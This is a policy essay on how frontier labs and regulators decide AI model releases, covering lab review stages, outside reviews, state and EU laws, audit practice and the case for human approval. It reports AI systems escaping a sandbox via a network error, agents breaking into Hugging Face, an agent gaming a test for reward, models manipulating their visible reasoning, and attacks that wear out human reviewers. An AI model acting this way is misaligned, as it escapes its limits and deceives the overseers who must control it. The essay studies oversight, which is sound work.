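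OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In August it had still not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By then it had set requirements for safe development that became stricter as the risk rose.

A smaller incident led to another pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

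OpenAI now divides a model's development and release into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During research, the model works in sandboxes with no live internet access. In internal deployment, staff can let it use the wider internet and the company's messages and code. Because the model can then do much more damage, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment.

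These protections take time and money. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team forgot to build a way to stop its own experiment.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that labs should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that a goal to build towards and admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those industries' are, because each new level of capability brings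 unexpected behaviour.

Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, as its August risk report describes. Its published policy relies more on disclosure. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model could be in use throughout that time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the criticism that a separate Anthropic compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment.

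Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Google DeepMind extended its own safety reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

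Reviewers approving a training run before it starts can't test the model, as they can before a release, because it doesn't exist yet. They can examine the sandbox, the monitoring and the plan for stopping, but they can only predict how the model will turn out. That is a good reason to review the run again while it is under way, as OpenAI proposes.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment as well as its claims about automated research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that it was, as Anthropic had argued, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training.

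They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement wasn't an endorsement of Anthropic's safeguards, though it could easily be mistaken for one by a reader who didn't know the reason for it. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic would then need better evidence of alignment, or stronger barriers, to keep the risk from rising.

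Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Their doubts are still informative because the report was supposed to make the case and they found it fell short. They could not tell from the report alone whether better evidence existed elsewhere in the company.

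The review appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's policy allows this order. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report before the board and the trust see it. In a full external review, outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the external review before the board and trust complete theirs, but does not yet require this. Under the present timetable, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw can influence the next decision more easily than the one under review.

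Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so outsiders will see some of the earlier stages too.

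SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not enough of a check because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR can criticise a release but can't stop one. The point about staff is less decisive, because although six people can't follow 30,000 agents, they could test the monitors that do, much as an auditor checks a sample of a company's accounts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. That route may matter most,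 since a quarterly report would come too late for some releases.

### A lab that can change its own rules

The two people who approve Anthropic's releases also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version made the biggest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version replaced this commitment with narrower promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a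 case and its own protections fall short of theirs.

Anthropic's reason is that a lab that pauses alone may let less careful labs set the pace, which could well be true. But the promise to delay no longer clearly applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which only some labs are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then, but it doesn't commit to one.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics attacked the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). If several labs have such clauses, one careless release could give all of them grounds to relax their requirements, and each relaxation could then justify another.

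The timing of Anthropic's rewrite also invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company might have changed the rules because they were about to constrain it, or because, as it says, nobody could apply them reliably. An outsider has no good way to tell which reason mattered more, even if Anthropic acted in good faith.

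In a minor case from 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the permitted interval from three months to six. It disclosed the lapse itself and argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. Still, few organisations under an outside regulator could double the time allowed after missing a deadline.

Some revisions have tightened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The policy also provides for anonymous reports of violations and protection from retaliation. Each year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

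People inside a lab may be the first to notice when it follows the rules without taking them seriously. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and then resigned. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the companies building AI aren't nearly careful enough, and that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or laws, to their culture. Few people would have been better placed to compare the published reports with the work behind them, though one resignation can't establish how well a company makes decisions.

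Both labs have said they would prefer common rules. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits, and any lab would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing one. InfoCom notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI cited its own training pause as an example of a costly choice it made without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards. In its policy, Anthropic goes further and suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

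## What laws and auditors require before and after release

The main US and EU laws on frontier models leave the release decision with the developer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report some incidents, but none requires a regulator's permission before each release or specifies a person who must approve it.

| Law | Must a person approve? | Published process? | Report afterwards? | Permit for each release? |
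|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Yes | Critical incidents, within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | No, but large developers must register |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, from 2028 | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | No, but large developers must register |
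| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No | In part; the Commission sees more than the public | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

### California makes labs follow their own rules

SB 53 came first, and the other two states borrowed much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a very capable model can fall below the computing threshold and not trigger these duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

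The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

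California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use one extensively inside the company. This is the closest the law comes to requiring approval, and it lets the developer choose who decides. The wording doesn't require a human reviewer. A developer could probably write a framework in which AI agents did the whole review, and California would then hold it to that framework.

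The developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer can publish it before the model's release or at the same time, so outsiders aren't guaranteed any time to object before release.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. But the developer can rewrite the promise if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to narrow its commitment to pause would have been lawful on those terms. The fine is also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer that only just reaches the $500 million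 threshold.

The incident-reporting rules are narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. With one exception, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm to meet the definition. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

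The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have to be reported. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more serious, but unless it hurt someone or caused damage on a huge scale, the duty to report it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and what their conduct revealed about future risk.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a lab can use a model internally without publishing a transparency report. But large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public will get an annual digest of incidents with the names removed.

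Much of this depends on what a lab chooses to tell the state, so SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law has no such test. Like California's, it requires developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

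New York remains stricter than California about reporting incidents. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident. The 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if it isn't certain.

From 1 January 2027, New York's registration rule bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to contain only the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts, plus whatever else the responsible office requires. The rule differs from a safety permit in that the section gives that office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

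Also, the statement describes the company rather than a particular model. It lasts two years unless something material changes, so a lab could release a dozen models under one filing. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

The registration portal opened in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. A new state office, DIGIT, will enforce the law. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the labs' frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. If the centre gets good access to models, the state could learn more from its evaluations than from the filings, but the law doesn't require labs to wait for those evaluations before releasing a model.

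Illinois has the strongest outside check of the three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

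Under SB 315, registration begins on 1 January 2027 and must be renewed every year. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins in 2028, together with the audits. The delay will matter little for most of the large labs, because California already requires a framework.

The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require that the documents be read on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois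 bill, the penalty for missing an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Like the yearly outside check in Anthropic's own policy, the audit covers whether a lab followed its procedures, not whether a release was wise, so a lab with a weak framework could pass every year. Labs now release models every few weeks, so an annual audit may come after several of the decisions it reviews. Still, an auditor who finds that staff skipped a required assessment can make it harder for them to skip one the next year.

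### Europe can intervene after release

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and most have signed a code of practice on how to do so.

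These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also lists recall and withdrawal among the Commission's powers. More detailed rules on how the Commission runs evaluations and appoints independent experts took effect on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

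The notification may give the Commission early warning of a model that is still in training, but a developer that has met its duties can release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission has much more power after release. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, far more than any of the three states can impose for a single violation.

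Companies could easily confuse these dates with a recent postponement. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or assesses credit, until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the amendment as a general pause. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule the week after the amendment took effect.

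### Federal testing in the United States

In the US, federal testing of AI models before release appears to be voluntary. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release, though no statute required it. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for a law requiring outside testing.

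The federal government can still intervene over particular models. Its June order on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already public. But a lab can't know in advance what such an order will require, as it could with a standing rule that every frontier model must pass a test.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI rules that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome would depend on the courts or Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

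### What auditors check in ordinary software

None of these laws governs a ten-line fix to a chat service. An accountant would probably do any outside check of how that fix reached users.

Many software companies commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the company's controls over security and related matters. The law doesn't generally require one, but large customers often do. Under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a company should authorise, test and approve the software changes it puts into use. The company can design its own controls for this, and the criteria don't require a person to approve every pull request.

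The same criteria expect a company to divide incompatible jobs between people, a practice called separation of duties, or to use some other control where that isn't practical. This separation matters even more for financial reporting. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a US public company must assess its controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. Auditors examine who can alter systems such as billing, because a developer who could change the billing code and approve the change alone could divert payments or inflate revenue.

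For a SOC 2 report that covers a period of months, the auditor usually tests whether the controls worked throughout that period. One way is to check a sample of changes for evidence of approval. Sampling often misses rare failures. If 1% of changes lacked a required approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change only about 22% of the time.

The auditor can also inspect the setting that blocks unapproved merges and check who can switch it off. A sound setting covers every change, including those the auditor never sees. However, Anthropic warns in its customer playbook that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the required number of approvals. A company that requires one approval per change could therefore show the auditor a perfect record even if no human had reviewed any of the changes.

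To close this gap, Anthropic recommends giving every part of the code an owner, making sure all the owners are people, and requiring their approval. Companies should also cancel an approval when new code is pushed, because otherwise an agent could add to a change after a person had read it. They should turn off the option to bypass the rules and keep owners' credentials away from agents. Protecting credentials would have mattered at the startup where agent sessions submitted approvals through the team lead's account.

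A company may instead tell its auditors that software reviews some changes. In one 2026 case, a security firm's auditors accepted AI review of low-risk changes, followed by weekly human checks. This replaces a control that prevents bad changes with one that detects them later. If changes go live within an hour, a harmful one could run for almost a week before a person sees it. That delay is tolerable for a spelling correction but much less so for a change to login code.

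The arrangement therefore depends on how reliably the firm sorts changes by risk, which an auditor can't verify just by looking at a setting. The weekly check would be more useful if reviewers looked at a random selection of changes instead of those the AI had flagged, and recorded how often they disagreed with the AI. Other auditors also aren't bound by one firm's experience and may want a person to approve the same kind of change, especially in code that affects financial accounts.

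### Banks and medical devices

Regulators in some industries have long dealt with models that change after approval. In the United States, bank supervisors rely mainly on guidance, and a bank doesn't ordinarily need a permit for each model. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the basic approach in 2011. They expected a bank to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had enough standing to challenge it, to keep monitoring the model in use, and to match its scrutiny of the model to the harm an error could do.

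This approach is hard to apply to a fraud model that retrains every night, because no independent team could examine 365 new versions a year. A bank would more likely validate the retraining process, including its data checks and the limits that stop a bad version from going live, and review it again when performance drifts. Software would then use the checks and limits that people had approved to decide whether each night's model goes live.

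The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs something like a permit system for medical devices. Makers of AI software that counts as a medical device usually need the agency's authorisation before they sell it, and a significant change can require another application. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they could bring. The maker can then release updates that fit the plan without applying again.

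Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans, and hospitals start buying a new type of scanner. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the model on images from the new scanner and release the update without a new application, provided the updated model still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. An update that also detected tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

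The method works because the company can list the changes in advance and measure what matters about each one. A frontier lab would struggle to write such a plan for its next model, since it often doesn't know what the model will be able to do until training is well under way. The method might still work for narrower updates, such as a new version of a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, with fixed tests for what it must catch.

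### Proposals for a power to refuse

Several proposals would require more than disclosure. In New York, Hochul is considering requiring "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A switch could limit the damage from a model on the lab's own servers, but it would not affect copies of published weights. Somebody would also have to notice the problem in time to use the switch.

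Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would intervene much earlier. He wants legislation that gives the government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

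This would fill a gap in the state laws, which require little more than a confidential summary when a lab uses a powerful model internally. But government reviewers, like a lab's own, couldn't test a model before training begins, and they would need as much expertise as the lab's reviewers. Officials could also use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, so a law would need clear grounds for refusal and a way to appeal.

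David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and writes long risk reports, and a rule requiring both would be easier for it to meet than for a newcomer. But a compulsory wait and a power to block training would most restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

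Whether the plan protected incumbents would depend largely on whom it covered. A revenue threshold like the states' $500 million would spare most start-ups, but a licence requirement for anyone who trains a large model would not. Pritzker made almost the opposite accusation, saying that many of those responsible for federal inaction were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. Both accusations concern motives and don't settle whether a particular rule would reduce risk.

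The shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on how far AI may exceed human ability would need a common measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as does the bits-per-byte score in Karpathy's loop. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score.

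An agreement among labs could start sooner than a law, but any lab could refuse to join, or could leave when the limit became inconvenient. Competitors that agree to hold back their products might also need protection from antitrust law, which only a government could give.

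## The reasons for keeping a human decision at release, and the objections

None of the main laws on frontier models requires a person to approve a release, so a lab could leave that decision to software. Vercel and the Claude Code team already let software approve many low-risk code changes. One argument for treating a model differently is that a bad release could do enormous and lasting harm, which seems to justify almost any amount of checking. This argument holds only under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic helps to identify.

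### When human review is worth its cost

Let p₀ be the chance that a change causes harm if it goes ahead on automated checks alone, and p₁ the chance if a person also reviews it and can stop it. L is the loss if the harm happens, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. The expected loss is p₀ × L without review and p₁ × L with it, so review pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to two cases. In one, an agent rewords a help page, and anyone can restore the old text in a minute. In the other, a lab releases a frontier model.

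| Invented figures | Reworded help page | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without review (p₀) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of harm with review (p₁) | 1% | 0.05% |
| Loss if it happens (L) | $200 | $50 billion |
| Average saving from review | $2 | $25 million |
| Cost of review (c) | $10 | $10 million |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

The release is 20 times less likely than the help page to cause harm, but it is the one worth reviewing because the possible loss is much larger.

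But that result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and review still halves it, the saving drops to $2.5 million and the review costs more than it saves. A company can estimate the chance for help pages by counting how many past edits it had to undo, but a lab has no comparable record of catastrophes. Thirty releases without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above roughly 10% per release. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without one. The calculation also assumes that all releases are equally risky, which is false because each new model can do more than the last.

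The loss is just as uncertain. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. These are minimums, and the worst incidents could be hundreds of times larger. If L is $1 billion, the review in the table would save only $500,000.

It is also hard to know how much a review reduces the risk. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody found out what harm the release would have done, if any. A lab could test its reviewers by planting serious errors in a practice version of its safety evidence and counting how many they catch.

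The formula also leaves out who bears the costs. A lab pays nearly all the cost of a review, but strangers would bear much of the loss from a disaster. If the lab in the table expected to bear a tenth of the $50 billion loss, a review would save it $2.5 million but cost it $10 million, so it would have a financial reason to skip a review that is worthwhile for everyone else. This supports the view in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough".

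### Harm that a lab cannot undo

Newman and colleagues also point out that other industries whose products could do irreversible harm have to meet strict safety standards. Irreversibility increases L in the formula because the lab can't stop the damage by rolling the model back. It also strengthens the case for waiting, since a lab can still release a model a month later but can't take back published weights. The argument is weaker for a model on the lab's own servers, which the lab can withdraw, as Anthropic did in June.

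Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares models to new drugs, which laboratories develop freely but have to test before they reach pharmacies. On this view, society should control release and leave research alone. But unlike an experimental drug on a shelf, a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

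### What a person might know that the tests don't show

A model can pass every test a lab has and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. As models overtake people in more areas, it also gets harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

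One of OpenAI's main safety tools is reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Newer models can do more without writing any reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

Even an accurate score can mislead. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing system, used the flaw to reach the original package, copied the code into its submission and received a high reward.

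More tests would help, but no set of tests can cover everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single answers. A model may also behave safely in tests and differently in use, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as described in Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*.

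A person would not necessarily judge the model better than software would. An executive who sees only the test scores has no more information than software that reads the same scores, and probably applies it less consistently. A person can help by considering something the tests left out, such as an engineer's worry about a strange transcript or news that criminals are using the previous model in a new way. They can also refuse to approve a release because an important test doesn't exist yet. Software can check whether staff ran every test on a list, but it is much harder to write a rule that detects what the list is missing.

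### Models that judge their successors

A lab that uses one model to help build and test the next could pass on the first model's faults. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

Pachocki notes that AI usually does the grading when OpenAI trains models to behave well. If the grading model can't detect a certain kind of deception, it could reward that deception in the new model during training and then miss it in the tests before release. The release tests would then not be the independent check they appear to be.

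This is a good argument for an independent judge, but the judge needn't be human. When no objective test is available, Macedo recommends that a different model judge the work, never the agent that did it. People still have an advantage, because their blind spots are probably less like the agent's than another model's would be.

A human judge is independent only if they look at some of the evidence themselves. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield quote two OpenAI researchers on how rare this has become. Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". The other, who posts as roon, says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. An executive who approves a release based on a summary the lab's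 own model wrote may add very little independent judgement.

### Someone to answer for the decision

After a serious failure, customers and regulators want to know who was responsible. In Photoroom's *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*, Marek Zaremba-Pike, the company's head of backend engineering, imagines an incident caused by code that an agent wrote and an engineer approved. Everyone involved can blame someone else, because the product team didn't choose the implementation, the engineer didn't shape the approach, and the managers only wanted more output.

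Naming a person in advance prevents this and may also improve decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the same holds for people who approve releases, accountability lowers p₁.

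But it is unfair, and not very useful, to hold someone responsible for something they couldn't control. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Zaremba-Pike argues that whoever answers for a decision must be able to shape it, which means getting involved before the agent starts work. An engineer under pressure to merge a finished pull request has little control, while a chief executive who can order more tests, restrict access or cancel the launch has much more. The argument from accountability is therefore stronger for releases than for most code changes.

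Accountability doesn't strictly require a person to approve every release. A lab could let software apply a fixed rule and name an executive who answers for the resulting releases, provided the executive could change the rule.

### Choices that no score can settle

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei's remark that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though good choices can make them very small. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

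Suppose a new model would help software makers repair thousands of security flaws but would also make a major cyberattack slightly more likely. Good tests could estimate both effects, but they couldn't determine how many repairs would justify the extra risk, or whether it matters that the people who benefit may not be the ones attacked. Macedo similarly argues that an agent can't work on its own towards a goal that is purely a matter of judgement, because no repeatable check could establish when it has finished.

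People can make some of these choices in advance by setting a threshold for software to apply, but choosing the threshold is itself a value judgement that someone still has to make.

This argument gives a lab's executives no special claim to decide. According to InfoCom, OpenAI itself holds that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the risk thresholds. An elected government would have a better claim than a chief executive to decide how much risk the public should bear, although it might know less about the model.

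### Approval without understanding, and approval by habit

All these arguments assume that the person who approves a release really judges it. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval of AI-written work "without comprehension" meaningless. They point out that AL4, the level at which AI leads the work, requires a human to approve the output but not to understand it.

People's understanding may also decline as AI does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite more recent evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the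 library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average didn't work significantly faster.

Someone who doesn't understand how a model was trained can still refuse to release it when two safety teams disagree about it, so "meaningless" is too strong. But the objection is serious, because if the approver can't tell strong evidence from weak, p₁ is about the same as p₀, and the review costs money without preventing anything.

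People who understand the work can still stop paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but one who gets five hundred will probably be approving them out of habit by the three-hundredth. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

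Attackers could exploit human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

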